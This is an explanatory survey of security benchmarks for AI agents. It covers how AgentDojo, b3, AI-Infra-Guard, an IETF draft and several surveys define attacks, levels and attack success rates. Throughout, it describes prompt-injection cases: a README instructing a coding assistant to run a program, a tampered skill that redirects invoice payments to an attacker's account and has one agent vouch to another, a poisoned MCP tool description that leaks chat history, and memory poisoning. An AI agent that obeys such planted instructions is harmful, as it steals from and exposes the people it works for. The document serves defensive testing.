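# Security benchmarks for AI agents at the model, tool, communication and system levels

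## What a security benchmark for AI agents measures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool, reading the result and choosing again. A security benchmark for agents is a collection of tasks and attacks, with a rule for deciding whether each attack worked. Researchers run an agent through the collection and report how often the attacks worked and, usually, how much ordinary work the agent still finished.

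The agent is the target in these tests. Other benchmarks measure how well an agent can break into computers or find flaws in code, and a high score on those doesn't show whether a doctored email can turn the agent against its owner. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, makes the same distinction and leaves out work on using language models to discover vulnerabilities. An agent whose own user asks it to do harm is a borderline case. AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious multi-step tasks, tests this case, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, includes AgentHarm among its 11 representative security benchmarks.

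### The agent loop and what hangs on it

An agent consists mainly of a backbone model, which is the language model considered alone, and a harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop. Dehghantanha divides each turn of the loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. The turns repeat until the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. On every turn, the harness assembles the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it picks the next action. This context includes the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls.

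All of this reaches the model as text, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. An attacker who can get text to the model can therefore try to give it orders, which is called prompt injection. The injection is direct when the attacker types the orders into the agent's input, and indirect when the attacker hides them in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant asked to find and set up a popular software project. The project's README file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program, and the assistant can obey because it has access to a command line.

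*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that users often want an agent to pick up new instructions as it works. An agent told to summarise one software issue may discover that it depends on another and summarise both, which is not an attack. The paper distinguishes such cases from attacks by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A benchmark therefore cannot count every change of plan as a security failure, and needs an attacker with a definite goal.

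Tools let an agent turn malicious text into harmful actions, and many tools now come from outside sources. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual way to connect them. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, presents it as an open standard for linking AI applications to data sources. The application the user runs is the host, a connector inside it is the client, and each outside service is a server that offers tools. The model learns what a tool does from a description supplied by the server, so a malicious server can put instructions to the model there, an attack called tool poisoning. The MCP specification says implementers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The exposure is large. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than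 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, and the company's own directory lists over 950 servers.

Agent skills are a second kind of import. The Agent Skills documentation defines a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. Anthropic devised the format and, according to its article *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, released it as an open standard in December 2025. At startup, an agent reads only a skill's name and short description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context, then follows them and runs the bundled code where needed. Someone who checks only the description before installing a skill therefore misses almost everything the model will later read.

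Christodorescu and colleagues compare skills and MCP descriptions to the scripts that a web page loads from other sites. Over decades, browsers have gained ways to confine a script's access to the page and to check that a third-party script has not changed since the page's developer approved it. Agents lack comparable protection. The origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and any sandboxing of instructions depends on the model having been trained to respect it.

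An agent that saves notes to memory can store an attacker's sentence today and act on it next month, after the email that carried it is gone. Attacks can also spread between agents, because one agent can pass a task, a claim or a permission to another that never saw the original attack. The third-party models, tools, skills, packages and servers an agent uses make up its supply chain. Supply chain risk is the expected harm from parts that are malicious from the start or become malicious after the user has come to trust them. The second case is known as a rug pull.

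### One altered skill, and four levels of testing

Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and prepares the payment. A second agent approves payments before they go to the bank. To read the invoices, the first agent uses a third-party skill that was harmless when the company installed it months ago. Then the publisher, or somebody who has taken over the publisher's account, ships an update that adds one sentence to the skill's instruction file, saying that suppliers have moved to a new bank account and payments should go there.

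For the theft to succeed, the model must first read the sentence and treat it as part of the procedure. The agent must then call the payment tool with the attacker's account number and send the approving agent a message that vouches for the new details and tells it to approve. Finally, the approving agent must approve the transfer, and the transfer must go through. Each step can fail. The model may report the odd sentence to the user, the harness may reject an unknown account, the second agent may request evidence, or the bank may hold a first payment to a new payee.

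The four levels of testing differ in where the attack enters this sequence and what the tester observes.

| Level | Where the attack enters | What the tester observes | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text in the model's context, with the rest of the agent fixed or absent | The model's response | Does the model accept the sentence about the new account? |
| Tool | A tool's description or output, or any input aimed at causing a wrong call | The tool the agent picks and the arguments it passes | Does the payment call carry the attacker's account number? |
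| Communication | A message between agents, or the protocol that carries it | What the receiving agent does | Does the second agent approve on the first one's word? |
| System | Any part of the deployed whole, including memory and installed components | Permissions, isolation, stored memory and the state of the environment afterwards | Has money left the company's account? |

The altered skill is a supply chain attack, and a tester could study it at any of these levels. To test the model alone, the tester can paste the new instruction file into the context and read the reply. To test the system, the tester has to install the update in a working copy of the company's set-up, connected to a dummy bank, and then check the ledger.

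The boundaries between these levels are not sharp, and other frameworks divide an agent differently. AgentDojo, for instance, delivers its attacks through tool results, which makes it a tool-level benchmark, but it scores them by the state of a simulated environment, as a system-level test would. It is still useful to distinguish where attacks enter, because testing only one entry point can make a model look close to safe when attacks through another often succeed. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, reports on four kinds of attack planted in the web environment. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with each kind at most 5.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. Direct prompt injection, however, reached the attacker's goal in 32.5% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

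### The parts of a benchmark

At every level, benchmark designers must define the legitimate task, the attacker's goal, the attack's entry point, the attacker's knowledge and resources, the environment, and the scoring method. AgentDojo is a good example because it keeps these parts separate and many later papers build on it.

The benchmark has four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds made-up data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, that the agent can read and change through tools. Some fields in the data are placeholders for the attack text. Every legitimate task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it, so that a tester can put the attack where the agent will look. Every legitimate task is paired with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack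 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, which makes 629 pairs, or security cases, in total. One banking case resembles the invoice example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file, while an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

The wording of the legitimate task affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's environments, sorts user tasks by how much they leave for the agent to decide. On the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, its attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user had left the action open and 13.9% where the user had specified everything. A benchmark made up of requests like "pay invoice 311, 400 euros, to the account on file" will therefore make an agent look more secure than it is when given requests like "deal with this month's invoices".

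The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing to the full design of the system. Debenedetti and colleagues let an attack include the user's name, the model's name or the exact names of the tools. In the invoice case, the attacker may or may not know that a second agent approves payments. The attacker's budget covers the number of tries and whether the attacker may revise the attack after seeing it fail. An adaptive attack is one that someone revises against the particular model or defence under test. Baek and colleagues want papers to state the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapted, because a defence that stops one stock phrase may not stop other attacks.

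The main requirement for the environment is that one run should not contaminate the next. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes running each injection 50 times, each time in a freshly created container. Repetition matters because a model can behave differently across runs with the same prompt.

AgentDojo's scorer is a set of short programs that compare the environment before and after the run. Another language model could instead read the transcript and judge the result, which would be easier to extend to new tasks, but Debenedetti and colleagues reject this because a sufficiently good injection may hijack the judge as well. Dehghantanha likewise recommends evidence that text cannot falsify, such as differences between files and records of network traffic. When the outcome is too messy for a program to score, people can read the transcripts, as they did for all 1,200 runs in *I Think,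 Therefore I Attack*, but this does not scale far.

### Attack success rate and utility

The headline number is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{security cases in which the attack reaches its goal}}{\text{all security cases}}$$

It means little without a measure of useful work, since an agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure. Hence two more:

$$\text{Benign utility} = \frac{\text{legitimate tasks the agent completes with no attack present}}{\text{all legitimate tasks}}$$

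$$\text{Utility under attack} = \frac{\text{security cases in which the agent completes the legitimate task}}{\text{all security cases}}$$

In an invented example, a tester writes 10 legitimate tasks and 5 attacker's goals for the invoice agent, then pairs each task with each goal to make 50 security cases. With no attack, the agent completes 9 of the 10 tasks, so benign utility is 90%. Under attack, money reaches the attacker in 10 of the 50 cases, so the ASR is 20%. In 30 cases the agent reconciles the invoice and the attack fails. In the remaining 10 the agent completes neither the task nor the attacker's goal, perhaps because it stopped halfway.

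By Debenedetti and colleagues' definition, utility under attack is then 30 out of 50, or 60%, because they count a task only if the agent solves it without adversarial side effects. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the measure more loosely, as whether the agent can still fulfil the user's request. If the agent also reconciled the invoice correctly in 6 of the 10 thefts, the looser wording counts those cases too, and utility under attack rises to 72%, although the company lost money in all six.

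The same paper accounts for repeated attempts with Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once in $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, of cases. Real attempts are not independent, because if one attempt on a case fails, the next is more likely to fail too, so the experimenter has to measure Success@N instead of calculating it. Even so, a single-attempt ASR understates how often an attacker who keeps trying can succeed.

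A low ASR can also have causes unrelated to security. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which they explain by noting that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo under the default prompt, but the transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The experimenters had to add a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act before they could distinguish resistance to the attack from a general failure to act.

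Defences can trade utility for security. *AutoDojo* reports that with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from less than 10% to 0.0%, but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter, more often than the fixed attack had without it. Reporting only the 0.0% would be accurate but badly misleading, because it omits both the lost utility and the adaptive attack's success.

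### Three things that "success" can mean

The formula for ASR does not define when an attack has reached its goal. In the benchmarks that Baek and colleagues reviewed, success can mean producing forbidden text, picking a malicious tool, disclosing information, manipulating another agent or changing an outside system. They propose separating at least three outcomes. *Model compromise* means that the attacker's content changes the model's response. *Agent compromise* means that it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action. *System impact* means a verifiable change in the system's state that is unauthorised, harmful or persistent.

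In the 50 invented cases, the model's response might accept the new bank account in 25, the agent might call the payment tool with that account in 15, and the money might leave in 10. The same runs would then give an ASR of 50%, 30% or 20%, depending on which event the benchmark counts as a success. If the model accepts the new account and the agent submits the payment, but the bank holds it because the payee is unknown, the attack succeeds under a benchmark that scores model compromise and fails under one that scores system impact.

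*ANGLER* records both whether an agent engages with injected content and whether the attacker's objective is met at the end of the run, and the two rates differ widely. Agents engaged with pop-up attacks 52.4% of the time, but the attacks succeeded only 17.1% of the time. For distraction attacks, the rates were 47.0% and 17.8%. Agents often began to follow an attack and then stopped.

Published benchmarks differ widely in what they count as a successful attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an attack succeeds if the attacker's target string appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes. This rule measures agent compromise, whether or not the action has any effect. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* uses a much stricter rule. When the attacker wants a connection that gives remote control of the machine, the agent must open the connection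 and the secrets must leak. When the attacker wants a backdoor in the company's code, the agent must commit the code and push it to the internal repository. An ASR of 30% under the second rule would therefore indicate a much more serious security problem than an ASR of 30% under the first.

System impact measures the harm the company cares most about, which is losing money, but it depends on the safeguards around one particular deployment. If the company moves to a bank that does not hold first payments, the five blocked transfers in the example become thefts, even though the model has not changed. Model compromise is further from the harm but easier to carry over to another set-up. A benchmark should therefore report both and define each.

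Attacks that lie in wait need one more refinement, because planting them and triggering them are separate events. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the personal agent OpenClaw, scores them separately. In the first phase the question is whether the agent accepts the injection, which for stored files the experimenters check by comparing the workspace before and after. In the second it is whether the agent carries out the harmful action once the injection is in place. Where the first phase was unreliable, they planted the poisoned content themselves so as to measure the second on its own. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) splits an attack on an agent's memory further and multiplies the parts:

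$$\text{end-to-end rate} = \text{injection rate} \times \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{usage rate}$$

The retrieval rate covers only memories that the attacker managed to plant, and the usage rate covers only those that the agent later retrieved. If 80% of attempts to plant a memory succeed, and the agent retrieves 50% of the planted memories and acts on 50% of those it retrieves, the whole attack works 20% of the time. A high rate at one stage can make an agent look much more vulnerable than it is. For example, if an agent acts on 90% of the poisoned memories it retrieves, but only 10% of the memories an attacker tries to plant are both stored and retrieved, the end-to-end rate is 9%.

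## How frameworks divide an agent into levels

Dividing an agent into model, tool, communication and system levels is one of several approaches in use. Other researchers use a different number of levels, put different things on each, or don't use levels at all. The choice determines how testers examine an attack. A tester who classifies the altered invoice skill under "packages" will inspect its files, which can reveal the added sentence but not whether the agent obeys it. A tester who classifies it under "agent behaviour" will install it and watch what the agent does, which can reveal a theft only if the tester happens to give the agent an invoice to pay.

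### Sorting the agent's components

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the telecoms operator China Mobile, assigns each component of an agent to one of four dimensions and defines 55 metrics across them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual work in progress that no IETF working group has adopted, and it is not an IETF standard. Version 00, dated 5 July 2026, expires on 6 January 2027, and its authors can replace it at any time.

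| Dimension | Components | Metrics | Examples of what the metrics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | The backbone model alone | 10 | Adversarial text, invented facts, bias, theft of the system prompt |
| Interaction security | User input, document retrieval, the MCP gateway, the interface to other agents, the parser for outside content | 14 | Jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, unsafe tool parameters, user approval of risky operations |
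| Operational security | Session context, long-term memory, the planner, the controller of the reasoning loop | 9 | Emergency shutdown, goal drift, collusion between agents, sandbox isolation |
| Basic security | The tool-calling engine, code sandbox, identity and permissions, third-party plugins, operating system, storage | 22 | Memory poisoning, tool poisoning, malicious skills, agent-to-agent authentication, component lists, log retention |

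Every metric is a pass rate, the share of test cases the agent passes safely, and a late response counts as a failure. Several of the 55 metrics don't involve an attacker. An agent can score lower for producing biased text, inventing facts or keeping audit logs for less than six months.

The metrics don't closely follow the component map. Long-term memory is an operational component, but the metrics for poisoned memory, memory isolation and tampering with memory files come under basic security. The code sandbox is a basic component, but sandbox isolation is an operational metric. When Han and colleagues tried their scheme on the Hermes agent platform, they reported two metrics under different dimensions than in their definitions.

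Basic security combines items from different levels. It includes tool poisoning, a tool-level attack; agent-to-agent authentication, which belongs to communication; and the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a system. The grouping seems deliberate, because *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a set of slides by Chen, one of the draft's authors, also puts identity authentication and supply chain audit under basic security. An agent could verify every other agent's identity perfectly and still load a poisoned tool, so an engineer can't work out what to fix from a single figure for the dimension.

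The draft has the opposite problem with indirect prompt injection, which it tests in several places. The interaction metric covers hidden commands in web pages, documents, search results and responses from outside services. Two basic metrics test search results and outside services again. An agent that obeys text in a service's response can therefore fail in two dimensions because of one weakness.

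Han and colleagues also describe five test methods:

- a static baseline test of the model;
- penetration tests that send batches of malicious input to the agent's entry points;
- simulations of long tasks, in which testers plant contaminated data and follow the errors as they spread;
- audits of tool calls, code execution and third-party components;
- attack-and-defence exercises, in which testers build whole attack chains, use search to improve them, and convert the results into scores.

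The static test and the penetration tests correspond roughly to model-native and interaction security, the simulations to operational security, and the audits to basic security. The exercises span all four dimensions.

The draft does not include the tests themselves, and it gives only a sentence or two of instructions for a typical metric. For plugin and skill security, for example, the tester uploads a plugin containing malicious code, then checks whether the agent blocks its installation and its behaviour at run time. Han and colleagues name some existing tools, such as the vulnerability scanners Trivy and Snyk, but they supply no malicious plugins or scoring program. Two laboratories could follow the same instructions but write plugins of very different difficulty, so their pass rates would not be comparable.

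### Matching each layer to a kind of evidence

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, divides an agent differently, by the evidence needed to establish that something is wrong. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence differs across four layers.

At the infrastructure layer, which covers model servers and agent-building platforms, the scanner finds flaws by matching signatures. It sends requests to a network address and compares the responses with 107 rules that identify software, for example by a phrase in a page's title. It then tries to read the version number and checks it against 1,443 vulnerability rules covering 75 components. Yang and colleagues claim almost no false positives for this matching, but that holds only for exact matches. Another 87 of the rules report a flaw whenever the scanner recognises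 the software, whatever its version, though the report labels these findings "inferred".

The protocol and tool layer covers MCP servers and agent skills. Fixed patterns can't be used to tell whether a tool's description matches what its code does, so a language model has to read the material. If the source code is available, the model searches it for ten kinds of flaw that Yang and colleagues describe in ordinary language. If only a live server is available, the model lists the server's tools, calls them with test inputs and examines the results. Much of each flaw description covers what the model should not report, because language models tend to report flaws that don't exist.

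Behavioural evidence comes from talking to a running agent. An attacking model tests for data leaks, tool abuse, indirect injection and access beyond the user's authority. It starts with mild requests and escalates only when the agent refuses. Where possible, the scanner uses a mechanical check instead of judgement. For example, to test whether an agent will fetch an address it shouldn't, the tester puts a secret string on a web page and looks for that string in the agent's reply.

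Finally, the model layer covers how often the backbone model produces content it should refuse. Estimating this rate takes many conversations, so the scanner rewrites about 7,200 harmful prompts from 16 datasets with a library of jailbreak techniques, and a second model judges the responses.

Yang and colleagues conclude from this that each layer should be tested with the least resource-intensive procedure that can produce the evidence the finding needs. This rule is useful beyond their scanner. It explains, for instance, why reading a skill can never establish an attack success rate.

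The line between behavioural and statistical evidence is harder to defend. An agent's responses vary between runs, so a single successful hijacking shows that the agent can fail but not how often. AI-Infra-Guard stops testing for a type of weakness once it has confirmed one case. This saves money and is sensible for a company that wants a list of things to repair, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for comparing two agents. Finding no weakness after a handful of attempts is also weak evidence of safety.

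The indirect injection test is also limited because its hidden instruction arrives through the user's channel. The attacking model pastes a pretend document into its chat message and asks the agent to summarise it, so a harness that marks tool results as untrusted would not mark the document. Neither long-term memory nor messages between agents has its own layer or attack family.

### Seven layers and four time scales

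*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model, which has seven layers. Two attack surfaces belong to different layers if they have separate trust boundaries and the controls that work on one don't apply to the other. Each layer relies on an assumption of trust that an attacker can exploit.

Chu then sorts attacks by the time between planting the payload and doing the harm. An instantaneous attack does both within one call to the model. A session-persistent attack does its harm later in the same session. A cross-session attack puts something into the agent's memory that does harm in a future session. The slowest class does not depend on sessions. It includes backdoors trained into a model's weights that stay dormant until a trigger appears, and gradual drift, where biased experience changes an agent's behaviour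 without any single malicious input.

Crossing the seven layers with the four time scales gives 28 cells. Chu sorted 116 papers into these cells, some into more than one, for a total of 144 assignments.

| Layer | What the agent takes on trust | Example attack | Instant | Same session | Later session | Not tied to sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Its trained weights | Jailbreak | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
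| 2. Cognitive | Its own reasoning | Hijacked plan | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | What it retrieves | Memory poisoning | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool results | Indirect prompt injection | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Coordination | Other agents' messages | Infectious jailbreak | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | Tool poisoning | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Governance | Logs as a true record of intent | Harm that nobody can attribute | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

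Only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%) fall in the bottom right corner, where layers 5 to 7 meet the two slower classes, although Chu considers the threats there the most severe. Chu also reports that no benchmark in the survey tests either of the slower classes.

The corner has only 9 assignments, but that is close to the number expected from the table's totals. Of the 144 assignments, 38 are in layers 5 to 7 and 39 are in the two slower classes. If layer and speed were unrelated, the corner would have about 38 × 39 / 144, or 10. So researchers have written less about the upper layers and less about slow attacks, but these counts don't show that they avoid the combination in particular.

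The counts are also imprecise. One person did all the coding, nobody measured whether a second coder would agree, and Chu claims accuracy only to within plus or minus one for any cell. Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster class, which can only reduce the count in the corner that Chu calls neglected. To cover thinly populated cells, Chu also admitted 26 recent papers with fewer than the usual 20 citations, which has the opposite effect. The corner's share stays below 9% in Chu's sensitivity analysis, so the overall finding probably holds.

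### What the non-transferability theorem proves

Chu also states a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. If this were true in a strong sense, a good test result for a defence at one level would provide no information about attacks at the others.

The theorem gives each layer a *representation*, the kind of data in which attacks on that layer appear. Memory attacks might appear as numerical vectors, for example, and tool attacks as structured responses. It then makes three assumptions:

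1. The representations of the two layers have nothing in common.
2. The control is "pure", meaning that it reads data from its own layer and nothing else.
3. The attacker introduces the payload only in the other layer's representation.

Under these assumptions, the control receives the same input whether or not there is an attack. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack})$$

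This is correct, and it nearly restates the assumptions, because a detector that gets identical input in two situations can't tell them apart. "Zero detection power" means no better than chance, so a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless traffic will also block about 5% of attacks that leave no trace in its input.

The proof depends largely on the word "localised", which can mean that the attack *enters* at one layer or that it leaves traces *only* at that layer. The assumption is about where the attacker introduces the payload, but the proof requires the stronger condition that the data the control reads does not change.

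The invoice attack meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Its payload enters through a skill file at the ecosystem layer, and the attacker's account number later appears in the arguments of a payment call at the tool layer. A check that compares the account number with the supplier records can stop the payment without reading the skill file. A control at one layer can therefore stop an attack that entered at another. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to this attack.

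The assumption that representations are separate is doubtful too. A skill's instructions, a retrieved memory, a tool result and another agent's message usually all end up as text in the model's context, where a single filter could read them. The definition of the foundation layer's representation refers to trained weights, but Chu's own example of a control at that layer is a filter that reads the text going into the model.

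Chu accepts that dangerous attacks often cross layers and describes three that do, but still concludes that an agent needs defences at every layer, because a rational attacker will choose the undefended one. That is reasonable advice, but the reasoning doesn't hold for attacks that must all pass through the same point. A thief who poisons a skill, an email or a memory still needs the agent to make a payment, so one good check on payments covers all three routes. That check wouldn't catch subtly biased financial advice, where no single action is obviously wrong.

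Before relying on a control, a tester should find out whether the attack changes anything the control inspects. For example, a signature check on installed packages won't detect a malicious email.

### Labels instead of layers

Since attacks cross layers, one option is to stop assigning each attack to a single place. Baek and colleagues describe a threat with four sets of labels:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

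Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the affected surface, meaning the components, state or resources that the attack touches. $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of boundaries through which malicious information or authority enters or spreads. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of security properties that the attack violates, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agent architectures on which researchers have tried the attack. Each set can have several members.

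The invoice attack affects the skill, the agent's reasoning and the payment tool. It crosses the boundary between the agent and an outside supplier of skills, and the one between two agents. It violates the integrity of the company's payments. The architecture label would stay empty until somebody ran the attack on a real pair of agents, but an empty label wouldn't mean that the attack was impossible. Keeping this label separate from the others is the most useful part of the scheme, because it stops readers from confusing imagined threats with demonstrated ones.

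However, the labels have no order. If the approving agent were compromised first and then persuaded the invoice agent to rewrite its own skill, the surfaces, boundaries and violated property could be the same as before. The two attacks would still need different tests and probably different defences. Baek and colleagues state that their representation doesn't encode time or cause.

Their survey also applies labels to whole studies, which can hide gaps. Suppose a study tests memory poisoning on a single agent and tool attacks on a group of agents. The study gets labels for memory, tools, single agents and groups, although nobody has tested memory poisoning on a group. Baek and colleagues warn against assuming that a study tested every combination of its labels.

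The labels still show where the evidence is concentrated. Baek and colleagues applied them to 22 studies that tried real attacks and released code, data or other material. These studies concentrate on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. They cover complex groups of agents, interactions with people, and threats that develop over a long time much less. This partly agrees with Chu's counts, but the two surveys draw on overlapping literature, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

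### The invoice attack in each scheme

None of these papers discusses the invoice case, so the placements below apply their definitions to it. The second column gives the level at which a tester would examine each step.

| Step in the attack | Level of testing | Han and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Chu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher ships the altered skill | System | Basic security | Protocol and tool | Ecosystem |
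| The model accepts the new account | Model | Interaction security | Agent behaviour | Cognitive |
| The payment call carries the attacker's account number | Tool | Interaction security | Agent behaviour | Tool execution |
| The first agent vouches for the account to the second | Communication | Operational security | No layer of its own | Coordination |

The schemes differ most over the word "model". In the second column, whether the backbone model accepts the new account is a model-level question, but Yang and colleagues reserve their model layer for harmful content, which an invoice payment is not. Han and colleagues have a model-native metric for conflicting or incomplete instructions, which might apply if the old account number were also in the context. Otherwise, the nearest match is their interaction metric for indirect injection. An agent could therefore get an excellent "model security"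 score under either scheme and still accept the new bank account every time.

The message between the agents is also hard to classify. The draft's authentication test, under basic security, checks whether an agent with a forged identity can join the conversation. The invoice agent passes because its identity is genuine, but its message is false. The closest metric for that is an operational one, which measures whether other agents act, without verification, on false conclusions planted in a shared knowledge base.

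The draft's skill test would probably also miss the attack. It uses a plugin that contains malicious code, whereas the altered skill contains one misleading sentence and arrives as an update to a harmless skill. The draft's separate metric for unreviewed components is more likely to catch the attack, if the company counts each new version as unreviewed. AI-Infra-Guard's skill audit checks for hidden instructions as well as dangerous code, but someone would have to run it again after the update.

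The altered skill is also hard to place on Chu's time scales. The attack is slow, because the sentence stays on the company's disk through any number of sessions until an invoice arrives. But Chu's coding rules for the cross-session class require the attacker to write something to the agent's memory, and a skill file isn't memory. The rules for the slowest class require either a payload in the model's weights or training data, or no payload at all. This attack's payload is in a skill file, so it fits neither class. If timing starts only when the agent reads the skill, the attack counts as session-persistent, although the danger began with the update. This may be one reason the ecosystem row has only one paper in the two slower columns.

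Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for different problems. Yang and colleagues use it in the usual sense, for harmful instructions in a tool's description, and they point out that an auditor can look for these without seeing the source code. Han and colleagues' "MCP Tool Poisoning Defense" metric concerns a mismatch between what a tool claims to do and what its code does. Its test deploys a server with fake functions and looks for stolen data or unexpected system commands. That test might miss a tool that does exactly what it claims but whose description also tells the model to forward every email to a stranger.

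### Threat lists and runnable tests

Many security teams work from a list of threats instead of any of these schemes. The best-known list for agents is probably the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, published in December 2025. It names ten categories of risk, but it isn't a benchmark because it has no tasks, environment or rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

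Benchmark designers can use the list as a checklist or a set of labels. Han and colleagues want their attack exercises to cover every category on it, and AI-Infra-Guard sorts its findings about agent behaviour by the same categories. Neither use guarantees thorough testing, since a benchmark could claim full coverage with one easy test per category.

Chu has a more basic objection to lists of this kind, which is that threats with the same label may need different defences. Chu's example comes from OWASP's separate list for language model applications, where "prompt injection" covers false documents planted in a knowledge base, strings of characters computed to break a model's refusals, and jailbreaks that spread from agent to agent. A company that bought one product to deal with "prompt injection" would probably still be exposed to at least two of these.

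Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They began with a long technical description of such systems and had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats, which an expert reviewed for accuracy and relevance. The final 193 fall into nine categories, including memory poisoning, trust exploitation and data leakage. In one of the more specific threats, an attacker submits a risky request just before a weekend, knowing that the system will approve it automatically if no human responds within two hours.

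Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on a three-point scale for each threat. Non-determinism, the possibility that an agent acts differently in identical circumstances, had the lowest average, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. They had set 2 as the minimum they expected. Five threats received no coverage from any framework. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage. That figure is for the initiative's guidance, not the Top 10 list.

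The 65.3% seems inconsistent with the paper's finding that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The percentage may be an average score divided by the maximum of 3. An average of 1.96 would give 65.3% and fall just short of 2. If so, a framework that scored the minimum of 1 on every threat would get 33%, and the top framework's lead would be less impressive than it sounds. In any case, the scores measure whether a document addresses a threat, not whether following the document makes an agent safer.

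Of the schemes compared here, only AI-Infra-Guard comes with tests that a company can download and run against its own agent. Han and colleagues specify tests that others must write. Chu releases the coding of the papers and a format for listing an agent's components, with 12 unit tests that check the format rather than any agent's security. Baek and colleagues offer a way to describe existing tests.

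Users can run AI-Infra-Guard at all four of its layers, but only the model layer gives results they can compare across models, because it runs a fixed collection of prompts and reports a success rate. At the other three layers, the scanner reports findings about whatever target the user gives it, and the attacking model generates much of what it sends to a live agent during the test.

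## Model level: testing the language model inside the agent

To find out how a backbone model responds to an attack, a tester has to keep the rest of the agent unchanged. Testers usually stop the agent just before the model reads the attack, save the model's full input, insert the attack and score only the model's next output. In the invoice case, the saved input would include the company's instructions, the descriptions of the payment tools, the invoice and the altered skill. The tester can give the same input to twenty models and see which ones put the attacker's account number in a payment call.

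This works because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so a saved context holds everything about the agent that can affect the next output.

### Freezing an agent in b3

The Backbone Breaker Benchmark, or b3, applies this method to ten invented agents. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) calls each saved moment a *threat snapshot*, which consists of the model's full context, a rule for where the attack goes, and a function that scores the output from 0 to 1.

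One snapshot shows a desktop assistant whose user has asked for the weekend weather in Rome. The context also includes the user's email address and earlier chats. The description of a weather tool on an MCP server contains an attack meant to make the model copy the chat history into a "notes" field when it calls the tool. The tool never runs, and the scoring function measures how much of the history ends up in that field. Other snapshots show a travel planner reading a malicious website, a legal assistant that has retrieved a doctored court filing, and a chatbot with a poisoned memory intended to make it talk only about Winnie the Pooh. The attacker types directly to four of the ten agents, while the other six encounter the attack in something they read.

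Each agent comes in three versions, for a total of 30 snapshots. The first has a system prompt with minimal security rules, the second has a stricter prompt and often more harmless data, and the third adds a check in which the model judges its own output.

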